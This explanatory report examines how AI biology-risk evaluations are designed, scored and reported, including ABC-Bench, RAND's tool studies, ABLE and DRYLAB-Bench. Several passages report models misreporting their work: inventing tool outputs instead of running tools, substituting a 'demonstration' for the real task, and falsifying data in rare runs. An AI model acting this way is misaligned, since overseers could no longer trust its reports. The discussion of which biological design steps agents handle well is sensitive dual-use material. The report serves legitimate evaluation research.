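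Some of these tests had been poor stand-ins from the start. Ho and Berg thought many questions in one widely used set resembled a science quiz. Another set tested whether models could find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to get closer to practical work. Its 322 questions, some with images, are mostly about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. The test focuses on tacit knowledge and on methods that could be misused, but leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

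The test is hard even for specialists. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. The format may be part of the reason. Some of SecureBio's tests use multiple-response questions, in which a person must pick every correct statement to get the mark. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

In 2025, Ho and Berg named this test as the exception to saturation. SecureBio reported that by April 2026 an early version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0%, beating every expert who had taken the test. Models can still score much higher, so the test remains useful for comparing one model's knowledge with another's, but it has little use left for comparing models with people.

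Scores can mislead even when the questions are harder. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions in a benchmark but answers the other 25% correctly. If that 25% covers everything needed for one dangerous task, the low score makes the model look safer than it is. A score can also overstate progress. If 20 questions all depend on one skill, a model that acquires the skill gains 20 marks for a single improvement.

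Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio has moved from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands people's ability to cause harm. They still consider it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Developers have good reason to keep using question sets, which compare many models cheaply, but a high score alone is not a sound basis for a release decision.

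### Questions that still separate models

Since many questions have become too easy, evaluators need a way to find the ones that are still worth asking. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a version in which a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

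P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability near b.

Suppose an older model has an ability of 1 and a newer one has an ability of 2. On an easy question, with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 2, the older model would be right 98% of the time and the newer one 99.8%, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing from it. On a hard question, with a difficulty of 1.5 and the same discrimination, the chances would be 27% and 73%. If the hard question had a discrimination of only 0.5, perhaps because its wording was ambiguous, the chances would be 44% and 56%, and it would be a poor test despite being hard.

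The usual measure of how much an evaluator learns from a question is a²P(1 − P). For a model halfway between these two, it is 1 for the hard question and 0.027 for the easy one, so the evaluator would need about 38 easy questions to learn as much as from one hard question. Questions that every model passes, or that every model fails, don't help the evaluator distinguish between models.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study from August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used this method to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, but a group of tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

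An average score can hide such gains. Suppose every model passes the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions, and on the other 20 an older model gets 5 right and a newer one gets 15. The score on those 20 questions triples, but the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, which looks like a small gain on a nearly solved benchmark.

The method only compares models with one another, so it cannot show by itself that any of them is dangerous. The link between the hard tasks and real-world risk rests on expert judgement. Keeping only the questions that separate today's models would also discard the ones they all fail, and the first success on one of those may be the earliest warning of a new capability.

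The estimates are also unstable because there are far fewer language models than students sitting an exam. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models on eight benchmarks of refusals and truthfulness. They split the models in half and picked the 25 questions from one benchmark that discriminated best between models in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A statistical correction raised this to 68%. With the correction, the researchers could recover the three main traits behind the eight benchmarks from three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the total questions.

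### How choices in a test shape its meaning

Two evaluators can start from the same threat model and still get results that mean different things. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on RAND's own tests in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* to argue that what a result means depends on how evaluators define, design, run, score and document a test, and that evaluators often leave these choices unstated. They consider agent tests promising but easy to misread, and write mainly for policymakers who have to act on the results.

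The definition of success limits what a result can show. Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could operate a protein-design tool, so an agent could pass with a protein that would never work. If they had required a working protein, a failure could have been caused by the tool rather than the agent.

The design of a test affects how agents compare with people. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues asked expert biologists to solve the tasks by writing code, as the agents did, and every agent beat the median expert. But biologists would normally use dedicated design software for some of this work, and several of the experts made programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues accept that the experts might have done better with their usual tools, so the result is weaker evidence of superhuman skill in biology than it first appears.

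The number of times evaluators run a test matters most for unreliable capabilities. An agent that succeeds one time in ten may well fail all ten runs that Liu and colleagues used. It has a 73% chance of failing all three runs that Lee and colleagues used for their questions about choosing tools.

A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on one ABC-Bench task although it refused more than half of the attempts, because Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the average. Counting each refusal as zero would have put the score below 50%. The perfect score is the better guide to capability, unless the refused attempts were also the harder ones.

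Poor documentation can make even a careful test impossible to interpret. Ho and Berg cite a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times the performance of people using the internet. Those people scored 25%, which seems to put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether 125% was possible.

### How much to publish

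Evaluators sometimes have good reason to be vague. A full account of a biological test could show a would-be attacker which obstacles matter and which models help most with them. But outsiders cannot check a result if they don't know what the evaluators did. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but doubt that it explains every omission, since publishing the range of a score would pose little danger. They also point out that a company has an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability brings extra work and restrictions. They suggest that tests by independent organisations may deserve more trust.

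Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, proposes a compromise with three levels of disclosure:

- Public reports would give the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. For a benchmark, they would include an example question with any hazardous details removed.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers, would also get full threat models, detailed methods and an account of how evaluators enhanced the model's performance.
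- Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private question sets would go only to those who need them to reduce the risk. Details of a vulnerability could spread further once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

How much to publish can depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little more than its overall risk level. Some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. This seems right, because such a claim is only as reliable as the effort to elicit the capability. However, the Forum reserves details of elicitation for trusted networks. Many experts wanted to make them public, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent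 on elicitation.

Secrecy also protects the tests. Lee and colleagues described the format of their questions about choosing tools but did not publish the questions, so that the test would stay valid for future models. SecureBio has kept several of its newer question sets private. Liu and colleagues published their scores and methods for ABC-Bench but withheld the prompt for the most sensitive task.

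Tiered reporting does less to counter the incentive to underreport, because the company that runs a test usually also decides which tier each finding belongs in. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether the company left out a detail because it was hazardous or because it was embarrassing. An outside body, such as a government institute or an independent tester, would need to see the restricted material to check.

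## Agent tests in biology and their results

Five studies from 2026 describe their tasks and scores in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results. RAND tested agents on DNA design in February. In June, Liu and colleagues at SecureBio released ABC-Bench, and Lee and colleagues at RAND released their study of biological tools. Cai and colleagues, also at SecureBio, released ABLE in September. Wang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University released DRYLAB-Bench in October. The agents in these tests chose and ran software, redesigned proteins, designed DNA and wrote programs for a laboratory robot.

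### Designing DNA and programming a robot

ABC-Bench has three tasks. In the fragment task, an agent has to divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and that would rejoin correctly. In the robot task, it writes a program for a machine that measures and mixes liquids. The third task concerns the screening of DNA orders.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. Software graded the answers and gave partial credit, so a score of 1 means the agent met every criterion. The table shows each model's average score over the attempts it did not refuse, with refusal rates above 5% in brackets.

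| Model | Fragment task | Screening task | Robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | – (90%) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | – (100%) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | – (100%) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | – (100%) | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
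| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Plenty of published guidance exists on the fragment and robot tasks, which probably explains many of the high scores. Both tasks are also essentially coding tasks. Liu and colleagues consider this the benchmark's most important limitation, because an agent that can find the relevant biology and program well will score highly.

Agents seem to have improved quickly at this kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, averages 0.62 over the three tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, averages 0.91. The experts average 0.25. The comparison between the models is rough because they come from different companies.

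### How good were the experts?

The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience. They also had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and at least two years in Python. They could spend up to five hours on each task and received $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI. Together they worked for 175 hours. The results include 12 experts for the fragment task, 13 for the screening task and nine for the robot task.

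Every model that gave usable answers beat the median expert on every task, but the median expert was very easy to beat. On the fragment task, a model that scored 0.75 beat seven of the 12 experts, while a model that scored 0.76 and one with a perfect score each beat 11. One expert must therefore also have had a perfect score, and four must have scored about 0.75. Since the experts' average was 0.33, the other seven must have scored almost zero, so a model could beat the median expert on this task by getting anything right.

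The same arithmetic gives a similar result for the screening task, where the bottom seven of the 13 experts averaged at most about 0.04. No expert scored near the average of 0.33 on the fragment task. The experts either mostly succeeded or failed completely, and those who mostly succeeded did about as well as the weaker models. The best agents consistently matched the best of a dozen biologists.

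The reason so many experts scored zero is unclear. Some made programming mistakes, and biologists would normally use dedicated software for part of this work. Their pay also didn't depend on their scores, and they got no feedback on one task before starting the next. On the other hand, their instructions contained more biological guidance than the agents' did. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that agents outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The results are good evidence that agents can do these tasks, but much weaker evidence that they understand biology better than a PhD biologist.

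### The robot task, from prompt to grade

The agent receives a written brief asking it to program a low-cost robot to join pieces of DNA with a commercial kit, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The brief lists the robot's attachments and the position of every liquid, and the agent can open the kit's manual as a file. Liu and colleagues added this file after noticing that agents kept looking for the manual online but could not fetch it with their web tool. The human experts could read it on the internet. Without the file, a low score might have reflected a poor web tool rather than the agent's ability.

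The agent can run commands, write Python, search the web and test its program in a simulator. It calculates how much of each liquid to use, writes the program, tests it, corrects any errors and submits the result. It decides without help when the program is ready to submit.

A grading program then checks whether the code runs, loads the right equipment, and uses the correct volumes, transfers and incubation. The agent gets credit for each criterion it meets, so it could score fairly well with code that would fail in a laboratory because of one mistake in the volumes.

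Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51, but its scores varied so widely between runs that it must have done very well on some and very badly on others, so its average is a poor predictor of what a user would get from one attempt.

### Why the laboratory runs went better

In June 2025, SecureBio tested whether a program written by an AI model would work on a real robot. The team used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which is not in the table, because it did well on the robot task and could interpret photographs. The simulation had used a different model of robot.

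A person gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot and a list of where each liquid was. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program would not start, the person sent the model the error message and asked for a correction. Usually the model had used the wrong name for a piece of equipment or a wrong command for the robot's gripper, and it fixed the problem on the next try. Once the program started, the person changed nothing. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

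The model had done worse in simulation, where, as Liu and colleagues suspect, it sometimes submitted programs without testing them properly.

In a hypothetical test, 60 of every 100 first drafts contain an error that stops the program. If the agent fixes half of these by itself, it submits 70 working programs and 30 broken ones. If a person returns every broken program with its error message, and the agent can fix each one, all 100 eventually run. An agent can therefore look much more capable when someone makes it check its work.

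Error messages catch only some mistakes, though. A program with the wrong volumes may run and still ruin the experiment, so the model also had to get the volumes right, or nearly right, without help. A real reaction may tolerate small errors that the automatic grader would penalise, which could be another reason for the better results.

Three successes out of three are encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that works only 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. The DNA was also a test piece that the manufacturer includes to check that the kit works, so it was about the easiest possible case.

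### From a design to physical DNA

RAND's February study, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, centred on a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in a user's own laboratory. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with a simulated version of the machine's controls and designed DNA for an influenza protein and for green fluorescent protein, the harmless marker used in RAND's later study.

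Models older than GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently missed one step in the design. A few lines of code would have fixed the error, but without them the pieces would not have assembled. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the step reliably and passed every check, including expert review. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did so only for the harmless protein, because they refused every influenza request.

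ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), another summary, says that all eight models produced biologically coherent DNA segments in some attempts. This is compatible with the split between generations, because a segment can be coherent and still not fit together with its neighbours.

RAND also tested one design in the laboratory. An agent based on o3 designed DNA for the fluorescent protein, and the researchers had the DNA made and put into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent also wrote the laboratory protocol, which needed only minor changes. o3 belongs to the older generation of models and generally did poorly in the computer-based tests, but this design still worked.

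### Choosing a biological tool

In the ABC-Bench and benchtop tasks, agents mostly used ordinary code and general biological knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could find and run specialised biological tools. They used four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight models, which anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

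The first part had 61 questions, each asked in two formats, three times per model. In one format, the agent chose from a list of 53 tools, identified only by name. In the other, it had to come up with a suitable tool itself. Agents could search the web in both formats.

Thirty-two of the questions asked which tool performs a certain function, without mentioning a particular protein or purpose. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these when they could choose from the list, and all of them did slightly worse without it. Random guessing would have given about 2% on a question with one correct answer.

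The other 29 questions described a realistic project with a goal and constraints. Many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals account for part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored noticeably lower.

Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets of questions separately instead of adding a project to each plain question, so the second set may be harder. The evidence therefore does not quite support the conclusion that agents know the tools but cannot apply that knowledge. A better test would pair questions that need the same tool, one with the surrounding project and one without.

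### Running the tool

For the second part, Lee and colleagues gave agents the code of two tools and ten attempts at each version of each task. One tool forecasts how viral proteins may mutate. The researchers removed the results tables from a published paper and its code, then asked agents to recalculate one result. This task was a good choice because it has an exact answer and a successful agent only reproduces public results. An agent passed if its final number was within 0.01 of the correct one.

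The other tool designs proteins, and the researchers used six checks for it. Three covered the mechanics, such as whether the agent produced a valid file and used the tool's main functions. The other three covered whether the protein began correctly, had a suitable length and differed enough from the original. None tested whether the protein would work.

Most agents that attempted the tasks could do them, but few did so every time. Their failures were often small. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked gaps in a data file and produced a fluorescent protein of the wrong length. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a protein that began incorrectly, even though the tool's output showed the mistake. Grok 4.3 often gave up when it found the computer had no graphics processor, although it had been told the hardware was sufficient. It then ran what it called a demonstration, which did not use the tool.

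Lee and colleagues think a user could have prevented many of these failures by asking a few questions, even without knowing the tool. One message would probably have been enough to prevent Grok's. The researchers did not test this, so how much a user would help is still unknown.

### More biological detail did not reliably help

Lee and colleagues also tested each task with three or four versions of the prompt, from a basic request to one with detailed biological information. The versions were meant to imitate users with increasing expertise, and one might expect agents to do steadily better as the information increased.

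They did so only in some cases. For the fluorescent protein, the more detailed prompts included the expected length, which removed a main cause of failure. The most detailed prompt also listed the parts the agent should leave unchanged, and nearly every successful agent then kept them.

With the influenza protein, agents did worse as prompts became more detailed. Their most common mistake was relying on one data source when the task needed two. Lee and colleagues speculate that the extra detail drew agents' attention to the source they were already using. This result is uncertain because the two models expected to be strongest mostly did not attempt the task. For the forecasting tool, extra detail had no consistent effect.

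Extra information seems to help when it addresses a mistake the agent would otherwise make. Giving the agent the protein's length helped, but giving it general background on the forecasting tool did not. This makes it harder to predict who would benefit most from an agent. A biologist may know a lot that is unrelated to why the agent is failing, while someone experienced with agents might notice the problem without understanding much of the biology.

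### A protein project in eight steps

RAND's study tested each tool separately, while Cai and colleagues tested the eight steps of a whole protein-design project, from finding the protein's structure to choosing the best redesigned versions. The agents used ProteinMPNN, which proposes new sequences for a given structure, and interpreted results from AlphaFold 3. In a separate planning task before these steps, the agents had to describe the whole project given a general goal.

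Seven of the 15 models refused everything. Of the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Both always found the structure, prepared it correctly and chose suitable tools, but they were much weaker at deciding how to change the protein. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score on that step, 0.30, and five of the eight models averaged zero.

Eleven experts also did three of the nine tasks. They averaged 0.55 on planning, while the best models scored around 0.9. The experts had only an hour for this task, and the grading rewarded complete plans, which probably favours a model that can write a long list of steps in seconds. The experts averaged 0.86 on running ProteinMPNN, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and better than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.76. They averaged 0.70 on choosing the best designs, against 0.90 and 0.92 for the two models.

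These experts did far better at practical work than those in ABC-Bench, probably because Cai and colleagues looked for people who already knew such tools. Experts with this experience averaged 0.94 using ProteinMPNN, while the others averaged 0.72. An expert baseline can therefore depend as much on whom researchers recruit as on how hard the task is.

An agent's low chance of completing a perfect project, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 2.7%, does not show that it is worse than a specialist, because the experts did not always get full marks either. They did so 50% of the time when running ProteinMPNN and 30% of the time when choosing designs. If the two steps were independent, the experts would get full marks on both 15% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.

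Some low scores also had little to do with biology. DeepSeek V3.2 often ended a task early without using any tools. It averaged 0.29 on running ProteinMPNN, but 0.97 when Cai and colleagues excluded the runs it had abandoned. The same exclusion raised Kimi K2's average from 0.48 to 0.96. The higher figures may be too high, since a model may be more likely to abandon a run that is going badly. Still, a scaffold that prompted the model to continue might recover much of the difference. Several models also invented a tool's output instead of running the tool. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro never did this.

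### Scoring designs against old experiments

ABLE could check whether an agent followed a sensible procedure, but not whether the proteins it designed would behave as intended. Wang and colleagues addressed this by scoring designs against published experiments. Their 30 scenarios draw on 187,695 measurements of the effects of changing a single amino acid in a protein.

An agent proposes changes, and a program looks up the measured effect of each one and converts it into standard deviations in the riskier direction. It then averages the agent's three preferred changes, weighted by how confident the agent was in each. Suppose the three have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and the agent gave them confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The result is

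(0.9 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.525.

The agent can consult six biological tools over up to four rounds, and none of the tools contains the measurements used for scoring. The gain from the tools and extra rounds averaged 0.116 but varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.21, Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, and two models did slightly worse. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, 0.47, but that figure is based on only three attempts because it refused the other 87 of its 90.

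Models that started with lower scores tended to gain more. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the tools limit how high a model can score, and that stronger models were already near that limit. They may be right, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a model that happens to do badly at the start will usually do better on a later try, whether or not the tools helped.

Tools could also mislead the models. In one scenario, a tool's output was almost the opposite of the laboratory results, and some models did worse after several rounds with the tools, though most improved. An agent must know when to ignore a tool as well as how to run it, and a test that grades only whether the agent can run software would not measure this.

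The method is cheap and safe, and it relies more on real measurements than any of the other tests. But about 16% of the agents' final proposals had no measurement, so Wang and colleagues estimated their effects with software. Each proposal was also a single change, which is far simpler than a complete redesign. Because the measurements are public, models may have seen some of them in training, although Wang and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the scores.

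### Where the results agree

The five tests cover different tasks and mostly different models, and no model appears in more than three of them. The newest OpenAI model in each test roughly shows how current its results are.

| Test | What the agent does | Newest OpenAI model | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND benchtop study | Designs DNA for a synthesiser and writes a protocol | GPT-5 | One harmless protein |
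| ABC-Bench | Designs DNA and programs a robot | GPT-5.4 | Three runs with a kit's test DNA |
| RAND tool study | Chooses and runs biological tools | GPT-5.5 | None |
| ABLE | Plans and carries out steps in protein design | GPT-5.2, which refused | None |
| DRYLAB-Bench | Chooses single changes to proteins | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier published measurements |

Agents do best at steps that people have documented well, such as finding a structure, naming a suitable tool or writing a program for a common robot. The contrast is clearest in ABLE, where models that chose the right tools every time usually failed to work out a good design strategy.

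The failures are also similar. A missing step in a DNA design, a protein of the wrong length and a misspelled equipment name are small mistakes that ruin the whole result. Someone who checked the output could catch many of them. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on its own and a user can rescue half of the failures, together they would succeed 80% of the time. RAND and SecureBio tested agents mainly without such a user, so their scores probably understate what a person and an agent could do together.

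The evidence about open-weight models is less consistent. In ABLE, all four open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones on most steps. In RAND's tool study, newer open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on the fluorescent protein. In DRYLAB-Bench, the open-weight Kimi-K3 scored highest of the models without tools, apart from those that refused nearly everything. Open-weight models seem to be catching up, but Lee and colleagues warn that their task may have been too easy to show a remaining gap. The question matters because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

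### What the tests leave out

None of these agents carried a project from an initial idea to a finished product. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy has six stages, but the tests concentrate on design and the early part of building, with almost nothing on release or amplification. SecureBio says many major barriers lie outside ABC-Bench, and the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

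Even within the design stage, the agents had help that a real user might lack, such as preinstalled tools and, in ABLE, the correct answers to earlier steps. DRYLAB-Bench has repeated rounds, so it comes closest to the complete, multi-tool projects that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it covers only single changes to a protein.

The tests also provide little evidence about uplift, because none compared people doing the same task with and without an agent. ABC-Bench and ABLE compared agents with experts, which shows whether an agent could replace some of an expert's work, but not how much a beginner would achieve with the agent's help. Cai and colleagues suggest using ABLE's tasks to measure this in future studies.

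Laboratory judgement is another gap. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* points out that evaluators often test models on general reasoning and scientific knowledge instead of problems scientists face in experiments, such as working out why cells have died. The company has published a benchmark to help fill this gap, and thinks AI needs to get better at reasoning like an expert in the laboratory. Benchling sells software to laboratories, so it has an interest in the subject, but its view fits the results of ABLE, where models were better at finding information than at deciding what to do with it.

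### Results for newer models

By the time researchers publish a test, developers have often released stronger models. ABLE came out in September 2026, but its best performers were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. Of the five studies, only DRYLAB-Bench includes a model released as late as September 2026. That model, GPT-6 Astra, refused two thirds of the requests, and Wang and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort, so its results are weak evidence of its full capability.

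Testing before release provides evidence sooner. In April, SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found strong results on agent tasks, but considered them less conclusive than the results on question sets. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how a "railfree" variant of that later model did better on the organisation's DNA screening agent task than any model it had tested before, although a malicious user would have found the variant's solution inconvenient in practice.

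Developers also publish their own results, and several use ABC-Bench in their system cards. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of red-team tasks in biology and completed 64.8% of routine ones, and that no other model it tested scored above 50% on both measures. The 50% threshold favors Grok, which still did not refuse about two in five red-team tasks. On a separate benchmark of biosecurity and monitoring work, Grok averaged 53.5%, behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

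## Running the tests and scoring them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives three scores for Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's staff got 55.8% when they counted every refusal as a wrong answer and 63.1% when they counted every refusal as a right one. SecureBio got 57.8% with refusals left out, and it tested a version from before the release.

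Evaluators make choices like these at every stage of a test. A bad choice usually leaves a sign that someone can look for.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | The model refuses a large share of the task |
| Scaffold and tools | The agent keeps getting errors from a tool, or stops without submitting anything |
| Time and token budget | Many runs end at the limit |
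| Number of runs | The score moves a lot when the evaluator repeats the test |
| Grading | An expert who reads a sample of answers disagrees with the marks |
| Review of trajectories | Nobody can say why the failed runs failed |
| Reporting | Readers cannot tell which of these choices the evaluator made |

### The model, its tools and its budget

A developer typically has more than one version of a new model. The public version has had refusal training. A helpful-only version attempts requests the public version would decline, so it is usually better for capability evaluations.

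OpenAI ran both the public and helpful-only versions of Astra on several of the tests for its Critical threshold. On a test of predicting how single changes affect a human protein, the public version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. On another test, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 respectively, below the threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore explain little of why Astra scored below these thresholds.

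Outside evaluators can often test only the public version of a model. Lee and colleagues used the companies' ordinary APIs to test closed models, so their results for two of the strongest models have many gaps. The scaffold also affected how often a model refused. On the fluorescent protein task, all the blocked attempts came from Claude Opus 4.7 inside Cursor, a commercial coding scaffold, but the same model attempted the task every time in a plainer scaffold.

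Prompts can go out of date as well. SecureBio's first prompts for ABC-Bench contained extra hints about biology and method, which raised the scores of earlier models. Liu and colleagues found that later models did better with a simpler prompt. Evaluators who keep using the prompt that worked best on older models may therefore underestimate newer ones.

Differences between tools matter less if the agent doesn't need the tool. The models in RAND's study had web search tools of very different quality, which could have made the comparison unfair. Lee and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the effect was extremely minor, because the agents already had the important information in their working folders.

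The simplest way to check a time or token limit is to see whether runs reach it. Lee and colleagues allowed four hours and either 150 or 200 messages per attempt, which they considered ample. A tight limit can hide a capability until a faster model is tested. According to OpenAI's card, two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that could design proteins successfully within the time and computing limits of one task. Earlier models may have lacked the ability or only been too slow, and a score of zero would not distinguish between the two.

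Published scores can also contain simple mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because its staff had configured the original test wrongly.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 samples, each one attempt at a task. The model refuses 10 of them and gets 9 of the other 10 right. It scores 90% (9/10) if the evaluator leaves out the refusals, but 45% (9/20) if the evaluator counts them as failures. If the model could have done all 10 of the samples it refused, it would have scored 95% (19/20) by attempting them. The results therefore show only that its true capability on these samples is between 45% and 95%.

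The 45% figure accurately reflects what an ordinary user would get from this version of the model on the first request, but it is a poor measure of the model's capability.

The 90% is the best single estimate of capability if the refused samples were about as hard as the others. This is plausible when an evaluator repeats one task many times and the model refuses some attempts roughly at random. It is much less plausible when the questions differ, because a model is likely to refuse the most sensitive ones, which may also be the hardest.

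The 95% figure is an upper bound because it counts every refusal as a success. This scoring suits a developer who wants to rule a capability out. If a model still scores below a danger threshold, its refusals cannot be the reason it passed as safe. However, the method can raise false alarms, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

OpenAI publishes both ends of the range for the four tests it uses for its High threshold. The column in the table that excludes refusals can be calculated from the other two.

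| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused about a quarter of the 60 questions. OpenAI used the higher score and treated the model as High. It also warned that some scores had jumped mainly because Astra refuses more than earlier models did, rather than because it knows more. Changes in these adjusted scores over time therefore partly reflect refusal training.

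ABC-Bench excludes refusals from its scores and marks the scores that readers should trust less. One asterisk means that the model refused at least half of the samples. Two asterisks replace the score if the model refused 90% or more, and a dagger means that it refused all of them. The marks are useful, but a score without one can still be quite uncertain. GPT-5.4's 0.91 on the fragment task has no asterisk, although the model refused 28% of the samples and its true score could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score does have an asterisk, and its range is 0.42 to 1.00. Printing the range would be more informative than an asterisk.

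Even counting refusals takes some judgement. Liu and colleagues counted a refusal if the provider's system returned one as an error, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted only part of an answer or none at all. They used a language model to find the second kind in the transcripts. An agent that did half the work and never mentioned safety would have counted as an ordinary failure. Lee and colleagues ended each attempt at the first refusal or filter block, and some agents had already done part of the task by then.

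### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance (0.74^10) of ten straight successes. (A two-sided interval, which divides the 5% between the two ends, would start at 69%.) In general, n successes in n runs put the lower limit at 0.05^(1/n), which is 37% for three runs and 90% for 30. Reaching 95% takes 59 straight successes.

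The same calculation works for failures, which matter more when the aim is to rule out a danger. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. An evaluator needs 29 consecutive failures to exclude a success rate of 10%, and 299 to exclude a rate of 1%. At RAND's limit of four hours per attempt, 299 runs could take almost 1,200 hours of machine time for one task and one model. Evaluators can finish sooner by running many attempts at once, but this doesn't remove the cost of the machine time.

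The error margin printed next to a score can hide this problem. ABC-Bench gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 1.00 on the robot task, with a standard error of 0.00. It is zero because the scores never varied, and it would also have been zero after two perfect runs.

Small samples also make comparisons between models unreliable. If one agent succeeds in all ten of its runs and another in seven of ten, the first may not be better. Two equally good agents with 17 successes between them in 20 runs would differ by this much about 21% of the time.

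Detecting very rare behaviour takes far more runs. In a safety test unrelated to biology, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of showing no falsified data.

All of these figures treat runs as independent attempts at the same task, so they apply only to the task that the evaluator repeated. Estimating how well the agent would do on similar tasks requires testing it on more tasks. Lee and colleagues calculated the margins for their questions about choosing tools from the variation between questions, which is the right method for estimating how a model would do on a new question.

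### Grading by code

Both ABC-Bench and RAND's tool study use ordinary programs to produce their main scores for agent tasks. A program costs little to run and scores the same work the same way every time. It can also check whether an agent did what it claims to have done. Lee and colleagues added triggers to the protein-design tool's code that recorded whether the agent had used the tool's main functions, so an agent that only claimed to have run the tool would fail.

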